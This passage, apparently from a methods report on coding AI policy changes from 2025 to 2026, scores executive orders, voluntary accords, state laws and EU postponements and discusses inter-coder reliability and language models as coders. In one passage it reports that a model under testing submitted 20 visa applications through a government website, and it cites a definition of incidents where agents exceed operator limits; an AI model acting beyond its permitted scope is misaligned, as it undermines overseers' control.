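The illustrative formula does not capture these differences. It scores both collecting reports and maintaining the benchmarks as government duties worth 0.67, so the series shows a loss in January 2025 and an exact recovery in June 2026. But the first duty was to make companies disclose something, and the second is to measure whatever models the government can obtain. To reflect that in the score, a coder would have to give the benchmarks a lower weight and state the reason. It is better to treat the two provisions as different obligations and print the preceding table beside the line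 on the chart.

### An accord that is "morally binding"

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the self-policing accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists six company leaders among the signatories, including those of Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord also states that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

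Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so it would be coded as voluntary. Six of the 20 companies it was meant to cover signed, which gives a scope of 0.30 and a score of 0.10. Stringency may be lower still, because the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to.

On December 3 the leaders of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's four central goals, with the companies to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines don't change the score, because a company that misses one breaks no law. But they let a coder check whether the companies keep their promise, for example by recording in January which ones had hired an auditor.

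### Is incident reporting now mandatory?

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, also created the hardest coding decision of the autumn. In early October, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. On October 9 the task force responded in a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional".

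Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Their headline calls it a mandate, and officials told them it was one, but the article notes that the statement didn't specify penalties or enforcement. The statement also names no statute. It refers to the companies' voluntary accord with Trump and to a "critical national security obligation" whose source it doesn't identify.

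What followed looks more like the construction of a voluntary system.

| Date in 2026 | Step | New legal duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| October 9 | The task force says that companies must report incidents | Officials say so, but cite no law |
| October 15 | It adopts its charter and asks Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process | No |
| October 16 | Three agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents | No |
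| November 12 | The task force discusses how to encourage reporting | No |

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relays a White House account that the October 15 meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day's guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), includes "Notify Government" as its ninth practice and describes all ten as voluntary. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

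The voluntary guidance is much more precise than the October 9 statement. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition also covers near-misses but excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. A company that wanted to obey the statement would have to consult the guidance to find out what counts.

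The coder has to choose between a bindingness of 1, based on the word "mandate", and 1/3, based on the text. At full scope the two values differ by 0.67, exactly the amount the series records for the end of Commerce's duty to collect reports. A coder who takes officials at their word would therefore show the United States regaining in one afternoon everything it had lost on reporting, plus a little more for binding companies directly.

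The entry should be 1/3, with a note reading "announced as binding, no legal basis given", because the statement gave officials no grounds to charge a company that kept quiet on October 10. There is some support for the higher value. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies, and a company that has watched the government suspend a competitor's model may not care whether a request cites a statute. But fear of what officials might do under some other law isn't a duty to report. The definition of a policy event covers this case as well as its reverse, a symbolic cut.

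The reports on the task force's November meeting strengthen the case for the lower value. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to make companies more willing to report, which suggests that the law did not already require them to. The article isn't a strong source, though, because it dates the meeting to November 14, a Saturday, and elsewhere calls it the Thursday meeting. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, gives November 12 and describes a somewhat different plan, to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks on them. The obligation track should show no event for November until an agency changes its own enforcement policy.

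PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on June 25 that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The bill belongs with the proposals in the series. The task force gave itself 120 days from October 15, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. If it produces nothing by then, the coder can record inaction on that date.

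### An order against other governments' laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Attorney General to set up the task force mentioned earlier, which would challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

The duty to sue California in this order scores 0 under the third condition of the inclusion rule, because it is not a requirement about the safety of an AI system. Without that condition, the formula would give the order a positive score for placing binding duties on government, repeating the mistake in counts of federal regulations, where an order to remove rules adds one to the total. The order still belongs in the series because officials presented it as a change to the burden on AI developers. Its direction is coded as "down, not yet effective".

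An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only a court, Congress or the state itself can end one, so any fall in the series belongs on the date of the ruling or new law, in that state's row.

### Three state laws

The laws at stake include some of the most demanding in the country.

| Law | Main demand | Status in December 2026 | Applied series |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Signed September 2025; applies from January 1, 2026 | 1 |
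| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed December 2025; due to apply from January 1, 2027 | 0 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Passed 2024; postponed from February 1 to June 30, 2026 | Unknown since June 30 |

A series that includes only reversals would omit California's SB 53, the first binding American rule written for frontier safety. SB 53 uses the same threshold as the Biden order, 10²⁶ operations. Less than a year after Trump revoked that order, California imposed directly on developers the kind of reporting duty that Commerce had only proposed.

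The applied and scheduled series also differ on the RAISE Act. Its value in the applied series is 0 in December 2026, but its value in a scheduled series for any fixed day in 2027 has been 1 since the governor signed the act.

Colorado's first postponement resembles the EU's on a smaller scale. It delayed duties by five months before anyone had to obey them. The value after June 30, 2026 has to come from the statute as it stands after the legislature's 2026 session, and a coder shouldn't assume without checking it that the duties began on schedule. A further delay would count as a second postponement. Repealing the act and passing a narrower one would count as a replacement, and the coder would compare the two acts duty by duty, as with the budget office's memoranda.

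### Does state law belong in a national series?

The case for leaving out California's law is that the series tracks whether governments have reversed their own policies, and the federal government should get no credit for a state law it wants struck down. If a coder combines state and federal changes, California's new duty offsets the federal rollback, and a reader will conclude that American policy held steady. The Oxford pandemic tracker had the same problem when a strict local rule hid the end of a national one.

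State laws also belong in the series, because developers have to comply with them as well as with federal rules. Since January 2026, state and federal law together have required more of the largest American developers than they did under Biden. A series limited to federal events would miss this increase and show only a loss of requirements followed by a few voluntary arrangements.

Both arguments are right about different questions, so the series needs a row for each government and a separate line for what a large developer faces in total. The line shouldn't be a sum. California and New York want much the same reports from much the same companies, and the second law adds less than the first. For each type of duty, the line can take the highest score in any jurisdiction:

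combined score = max(federal, California, New York, …)

Here is incident reporting, with scope set to 1.

| Date | Federal | California | New York | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January 1, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| October 9, 2026 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| January 1, 2027 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |

Summing the scores makes the burden appear to more than double between January 1, 2026 and January 1, 2027. The highest score stays at 1, which is closer to the truth, but it doesn't reflect the difference between 15 days and 72 hours, which can be recorded in a note.

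The combined line also shows what the December 2025 order could achieve. If a court struck down SB 53 before New York's act applied, the line would fall from 1 to 0.33, as much as it did in January 2025, when Commerce's duty to collect reports ended. The same ruling would not change a purely federal series.

### The British bill that hasn't come

The Labour Party's election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In July 2024 the new Labour government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. The government has not made the promised rules law.

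This meets the inclusion rule because ministers publicly committed to a specific kind of act. It isn't a cut, because British developers never had the duties, so the obligation track is 0 both before the speech and now. It also isn't dismantling by default as Bauer and colleagues define it, because that requires an existing policy to decay.

The British promise is harder to date than the EU's AI Liability Directive, which has an end date because the European Commission announced its withdrawal. The promise had no deadline and has not officially ended, and its wording, "seek to establish", was cautious, so it would be unfair to pick a day and declare it broken. The coder can instead enter the July 2024 speech with the proposals and add an entry each time a parliamentary session ends without the law. There is no planned timeline to plot beside the actual one, as there was for the EU's high-risk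 duties, because ministers never gave a date for compliance.

Britain looks the same on a chart of obligations as a country whose government never considered regulating frontier models. The two differ only in the column that records proposals.

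## How far does the series depend on who codes it and by what rules?

Two careful coders could score the October 2026 demand for incident reports differently, one going by what officials called it and the other by its lack of legal basis. It helps to know how often coders disagree, and whether that changes the result, before adding up scores like these.

### Agreement beyond luck

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same score. It flatters them, because some matches are luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Most of their answers fall into one category, so guessing would have produced nearly as many matches. Krippendorff's coefficient, alpha, allows for this:

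α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The two people in the example get 0.095. According to *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a common rule of thumb is to draw no conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.667 and to call data reliable at 0.80 or above.

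Here are invented scores for six items from the series. The coders rate bindingness as 0 (no measure), 1 (voluntary), 2 (binding on government) or 3 (binding on developers).

| Item | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect developers' safety reports | 2 | 3 |
| Budget office's 2025 memorandum on agencies' AI | 2 | 2 |
| Renaming of the UK institute | 0 | 0 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 3 | 3 |
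| Self-policing accord | 1 | 1 |
| October 2026 demand for incident reports | 1 | 3 |

They disagree on two items out of six, so *D*ₒ is 0.333. The twelve scores consist of two 0s, three 1s, three 2s and four 3s. If someone drew two of the twelve at random, the chance that they would differ is

*D*ₑ = 1 − (2×1 + 3×2 + 3×2 + 4×3) / (12×11) = 0.803

and alpha is 0.585.

That calculation treats the levels as names, so confusing a 1 with a 3 counts the same as confusing a 2 with a 3. Krippendorff's method can also weight disagreements by size. If the levels are quantities, each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two scores. Then *D*ₒ is (1² + 2²) / 6 = 0.833, *D*ₑ is 2.591, and alpha rises to 0.678. If the levels are only ranks, the gap between two of them depends on how many of the scores lie between them, and alpha is 0.626.

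So these coders pass the 0.667 threshold only if the levels are treated as quantities, which they aren't. The result also depends on this choice in Krippendorff's worked example, where the same set of answers gives 0.743 when treated as names, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as quantities. A coder should therefore choose the version of the coefficient for ranks before calculating anything.

With so few items, changing one score can also move alpha a lot. If the coders adopt a rule that a demand is binding only if officials cite a legal basis, and coder B changes the last score from 3 to 1, alpha for ranks rises from 0.626 to 0.938. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives a similar example with six items, in which changing one label lowers alpha from 0.7 to 0.24 while simple agreement falls only from 94.4% to 88.9%. For a series this short, a list of the items that coders disagreed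 about is more useful than the coefficient.

### How V-Dem handles disagreement among experts

Alpha measures disagreement but doesn't correct it. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates political institutions around the world, has to correct disagreement among its experts because nobody can look up the answers to its questions, such as how free people are from political killings. About five experts independently rate each country in each year.

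Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, separate two reasons why experts differ. Some make larger mistakes than others. Some are also stricter, so that one expert's "mostly respected" is another's "somewhat respected" even when they see the same facts. In the model, the expert perceives the true level with some error,

perceived level = true level + error

and picks category *k* if the perceived level falls between that expert's personal thresholds for *k* − 1 and *k*. The model estimates every expert's thresholds and typical error along with the true levels, and experts with smaller errors count for more.

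Pemstein and colleagues show the benefit with ratings of political killings in the Netherlands. When they averaged the experts' scores, the margins of error for the Nazi occupation and for the peaceful decades around it overlapped substantially, but the model's estimates for the occupation fell clearly below the rest.

The model can compare strict and lenient experts only if they have rated some of the same cases. Few experts know more than a handful of countries, so V-Dem also asks them to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries with no name or year. An expert who rates the vignettes harshly is probably harsh about real countries too.

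The AI series is too small for the full model. Five coders rating the bindingness of 14 entries would produce 70 ratings, from which the model would have to estimate 14 true levels, 15 thresholds and 5 error sizes. The estimates would depend heavily on the modeler's starting assumptions. Vignettes would still be useful. Coders could be asked to score one such as "An agency announces that developers must report accidents. It cites no statute and names no penalty." Anyone who gives it a 3 will also read the October 2026 statement as binding, and it's better to find that out before they rate entries that name a president.

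V-Dem's way of reporting uncertainty is also worth copying. V-Dem gives each estimate an interval that contains 68% of the probability, and treats a change between two dates as distinguishable from measurement error when their intervals don't overlap.

### Language models as coders

Language models could read far more law than five experts, and researchers have begun to use them for this. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make the most direct comparison with human coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts each, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models and three human coders (themselves). Alpha, which measures agreement, ranged among the human coders from 0.869 for identifying negative campaigning to −0.022, slightly worse than chance, for identifying emotive rhetoric.

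| | Humans with each other | Models with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks where humans agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks where humans agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The figures are average alphas and leave out the oldest model, which did worse. The models disagreed with each other mostly about texts that had also divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions. They support this with a second test, in which a clearer codebook (the written scoring rules) raised agreement among the humans on one task from about 0.27 to 0.64. Their human benchmark is low because the three coders had no training or practice round, and none of the tasks involved scoring a legal duty. But the finding about codebooks should carry over to the AI series, because most of its hard cases also come from ambiguous texts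 and instructions.

High agreement figures for policy documents need more scrutiny than they usually get. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave to 845 science and innovation policies from six countries with those that national experts had chosen for an OECD survey. It reports agreement of 84% to 95%, but it counts a policy as a match if the model and the experts shared *at least one* label. The 95% figure is for target groups, where the experts chose about 4.5 labels per policy from a list of 33 and the model chose about 5.6. Random picks of that size would match roughly half the time. The model also gave more labels for policy instruments than the experts did, 2,336 compared with 1,281.

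Cole and colleagues' results for single labels are more informative. Agreement was high for concrete categories, such as tax relief for companies' research, and low for vague ones, such as "firms of any age". The label "binding on developers" is about as concrete as "tax relief" when a statute sets a fine, but much vaguer when an official calls something "not optional".

The largest project specifically on AI policy uses the AGORA archive. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers from MIT and Georgetown compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. Six documents is a small test for a job that size, and CSET's summary includes no agreement figures. Systematic validation is still under way, according to the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

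The errors the MIT AI Risk Initiative has already found matter more here than a missing coefficient. It warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains governance language. A coder who used the model to score stringency would carry this tendency to read framing as substance into every entry. The model also misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the Initiative told readers to disregard the category's high ranking.

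Even correct classifications from this project would not measure stringency. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used them in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* to study 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted. A document gets the top score of 3 for a risk if it describes governance measures in detail, typically in a paragraph or more, and a 2 for a brief mention. A long voluntary framework could therefore outscore a one-sentence ban. The scale is reasonable for the study's stated purpose of measuring how much attention documents give to a risk, but the single line that revoked Executive Order 14110 would hardly register on it.

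Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they share biases. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of instruction files for software, three Claude models agreed with each other at 0.67 to 0.80 on a scale similar to alpha, but with human coders at 0.46 to 0.52. Disagreement between models is a good reason to recheck a text, but agreement is weaker evidence that they coded it correctly.

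### Rules to fix before scoring

Coders should not see who made each policy change, because party labels can affect how they code a text. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017), ten coders each read 200 statements about immigration with party labels attached at random. The labels shifted their codes when the party was the Greens or the populist radical right, but not when it was a mainstream party. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated the experiment on language models and found that mainstream party labels shifted the codes too. Newer models may be less affected, but it isn't safe to assume they are.

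For the AI series, one person would extract each duty in a standard form ("an agency must collect test results from developers every quarter"), leaving out the president, the governing party, the name of the body and the preamble. They would also replace both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" with the same neutral term. Other people or models would then score the extracts.

This will only partly work, because anyone who follows AI policy will recognize a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a language model has probably read the original order. So the coder should also run the party-label experiment on the series itself, by showing some scorers an extract attributed to Biden and others the same extract attributed to Trump. If the scores differ, the coder can publish the difference.

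**The codebook should be frozen after a pilot.** Nobody can write good rules in one go. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a dataset of AI laws, went through fourteen major versions of its codebook as the researchers came across provisions they hadn't expected. Such revision is normal and probably a sign of care, but if a coder scores 2025 under an early version and 2026 under a late one, some of the movement in the series will come from the codebook. Researchers can avoid this by revising the rules on a few trial events, freezing them, and then scoring everything again from the start. The frozen rules should include the score for a voluntary measure and the future date used for the scheduled series.

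The series should record doubt next to each score. The same researchers used a language model to propose codes and had a person check each one against the legal text. Every record made this way carries a confidence flag, and two researchers had to approve those with low confidence. This is slower than using the model alone, but it is practical for a series with a few dozen provisions.

When the coding of some texts remains in doubt, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a compromise figure. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, with all the ambiguous texts coded one way and then the other. In the six-item example, only the EU duties clearly bind developers, while the reporting instruction and the October demand are ambiguous. The share of items that bind developers is therefore between 1/6 and 3/6. Applying the rule about citing a legal basis would lower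 the upper bound to 2/6.

### The coded events together

All figures in the next table are illustrative scores calculated with the formula described earlier. Each entry has a weight of 1, except the three minor agency tasks in Executive Order 14110, which have a weight of 0.25 each, and the softer EU duty on AI literacy, which has a weight of 0.5. The scheduled series uses August 2, 2027 as its fixed day.

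| Date | Where | Event | Applied | Scheduled | Capacity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 20, 2025 | US | Executive Order 14110 revoked (rescission) | −1.17 | −0.83 | No direct change | Order called "harmful" |
| Feb. 2, 2025 to Aug. 2, 2026 | EU | AI Act duties begin in three stages (no new act) | +4.00 | 0 | None | None |
| Feb. 14, 2025 | UK | AI Safety Institute renamed | 0 | 0 | Mandate up | "Safety" becomes "Security" |
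| Apr. 3, 2025 | US | Budget office memoranda (replacement) | 0 | 0 | None | Less "bureaucratic" |
| May 13, 2025 | US | Export rule on model weights dropped (rescission) | 0 | −1.00 | None | None |
| June 3, 2025 | US | AI Safety Institute renamed | 0 | 0 | None clear | "Safety" removed |
| Sept. 2025 | California | SB 53 (new law) | +1.00 from Jan. 2026 | +1.00 | None | None |
| Dec. 2025 | New York | RAISE Act (new law) | 0 | +1.00 | None | None |
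| May 2026 | US | Testing agreements with three more companies | 0 | 0 | Access up | None |
| June 2, 2026 | US | Executive Order 14409 (new, partly voluntary) | +0.67 to +1.00 | +0.67 to +1.00 | Public reports stop by June 30 | Denies overseeing all models |
| July 27, 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus (postponement and other changes) | +0.50 by Dec. 2 | −1.50 | AI Office's powers up | "Simplification" |
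| Sept. 29, 2026 | US | Self-policing accord (voluntary) | +0.10 | +0.10 | None | "Morally binding" |
| Sept. 29, 2026 | US | Order on official wording (renaming) | 0 | 0 | None | "Super intelligence" |
| Oct. 9, 2026 | US | Demand for incident reports (voluntary) | +0.33 | +0.33 | None | "Not optional" |

The revocation subtracts less from the scheduled series because two of the unfinished agency tasks would have ended long before August 2027. The export rule's entry is provisional because the formal repeal came after the announcement, if at all.

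Three American entries are missing. The order that made Anthropic suspend a model would add 0.07 to the federal line. The national security memorandum of June 2026 would add nothing if it replaced Biden's memorandum, and 0.67 if both are now in force. Colorado's act has no known value after June 30, 2026.

### Three rules for drawing the line

The simplest rule is Knill and colleagues' count of tightenings minus reversals, with one point for each act. The Omnibus counts as −1 because two of its three main changes loosened obligations, and the stages of the AI Act don't count at all, because the EU adopted that law in 2024. The applied and scheduled lines add up the scores in the table. These are the illustrative changes between January 19, 2025 and December 5, 2026:

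| | Tightenings minus reversals | Applied | Scheduled for Aug. 2, 2027 | Scheduled for Aug. 2, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | +1 | −0.07 to +0.27 | −0.73 to −0.40 | −0.73 to −0.40 |
| EU | −1 | +4.50 | −1.50 | +0.50 |
| UK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California | +1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| New York | +1 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

And here are the other two tracks for the three governments with a testing body or regulator in the table:

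| | Capacity | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Access to models up; public reports down; no permanent director | "Safety" dropped, then "super intelligence" adopted |
| EU | AI Office's powers up; budget and staff unknown | "Simplification" |
| UK | Mandate up, with a possible cut on bias; most other items unknown | "Safety" replaced by "Security" |

The sign of the EU line depends on the coding rule. Counting acts gives a loosening, because the only new act was the Omnibus. Coding obligations in application gives the largest tightening in the table, because most of the AI Act's stages arrived on time. The original timetable would have given +5.00 by now. The scheduled line can go either way, depending on the fixed day. A figure quoted without its rule therefore doesn't show whether EU policy tightened or loosened.

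The federal line depends on how voluntary measures are scored. By simple count, the administration has tightened AI policy since January 2025, adding three measures and rescinding two. But all three additions are wholly or partly voluntary. If voluntary measures score 0, as they do on the day-after test, the applied line falls by 0.50 and the scheduled line by 1.17. The fall in the applied line would disappear only if Biden's and Trump's national security memoranda were both in force.

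With voluntary measures at 1/3, the scheduled federal line is negative only because of the export rule. A coder could defensibly treat export controls as trade policy and leave the rule out, which would give a rise of 0.27 to 0.60.

Capacity and framing don't move with the obligation scores. The British institute's mandate widened while the UK's obligation score stayed at 0, and the American center stopped publishing in the same month that the federal obligation score rose.

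### Doubling the weight of frontier duties

Many readers care more about the most advanced models than about hiring software or agency paperwork. A coder might therefore double the weight of every provision aimed at frontier developers: the instruction to collect their reports, the export rule, the voluntary access scheme, the accord, the incident reports, the two state laws and the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The figures are again illustrative.

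| | Applied, original weights | Applied, doubled | Scheduled for Aug. 2027, original weights | Scheduled for Aug. 2027, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | −0.07 to +0.27 | −0.30 to +0.37 | −0.73 to −0.40 | −1.97 to −1.30 |
| EU | +4.50 | +5.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| UK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California | +1.00 | +2.00 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| New York | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | +2.00 |

With heavier weights, every line that had a clear direction keeps it. California's obligations have risen and New York's are due to rise, British obligations haven't changed, and the EU will require less in August 2027 than it had planned. The applied federal line still straddles zero, so it remains unclear whether it fell.

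Comparisons of size are less robust. With the original weights, the EU gave up about two to four times as much of its scheduled obligations for August 2027 as the US federal government did, but the two losses are about equal if the weight on frontier duties is doubled. The claim that the EU cut more than the US therefore depends on the weights, and a coder shouldn't publish it as a finding about the two governments.

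The count of tightenings and reversals stays the same, but only because it gives every act equal importance.

### Why a statistical test would mislead

The federal applied line has 686 daily values from January 19, 2025 to December 5, 2026, but it moves on only four days, so the values form just five flat stretches. Software for detecting trends or sudden breaks will still accept all 686 values and may well return a result that looks impressive despite how little the line moves.

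V-Dem has the same problem with countries whose ratings don't change for decades. Pemstein and colleagues point out that experts judge such a period as a whole, so treating each year as new evidence would make the estimates look far too certain. They therefore count any stretch in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. By that standard, the federal line has five observations and the British line has one.

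Some arithmetic shows how little that is. Suppose that each act were equally likely to tighten or loosen policy, like the toss of a coin. The chance that *n* acts would all go the same way is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If each of the five federal acts in the count were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, all five would go the same way 6.25% of the time. That is above the 5% that researchers customarily require before they call a pattern significant, so this test could not have ruled out chance even if all five had been cuts. In fact, two went down and three went up. The acts also aren't independent, since the October statement on incident reports cites the accord that the companies had signed ten days earlier.

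A break in January 2025 is also hard to test for, because the series contains only one day before the revocation. Starting the series in 2023 would help a little, but the added period is when the same order was adopted and carried out, and any difference between the periods would also reflect a new president, a new Congress and better models.

Fitting a smooth trend to the federal series would turn an abrupt fall in January 2025 into a gradual decline and hide the date the coder had established. Pemstein and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried a model that assumed each year resembled the one before. Every expert had put Germany during the Holocaust in the lowest category for political killings, but the high ratings after the war pulled up the estimates for the Holocaust years.

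A significance test is also unsuitable because it addresses sampling error, and a coder who follows the inclusion rule tries to record every event rather than a sample. The uncertainty is about whether a demand was binding or whether two memoranda are equivalent, and the ranges in the tables show it directly.

Pooling the jurisdictions to get more data would make matters worse. On the scheduled line for August 2, 2027, at the original weights, the EU is down 1.50, the federal government is down between 0.40 and 0.73, the UK is unchanged, and California and New York are up 1.00 each. Their average lies between −0.05 and +0.02, so the pooled line would look flat on a chart even though four of the five jurisdictions moved. Pooling would also give New York the same weight as the whole EU.
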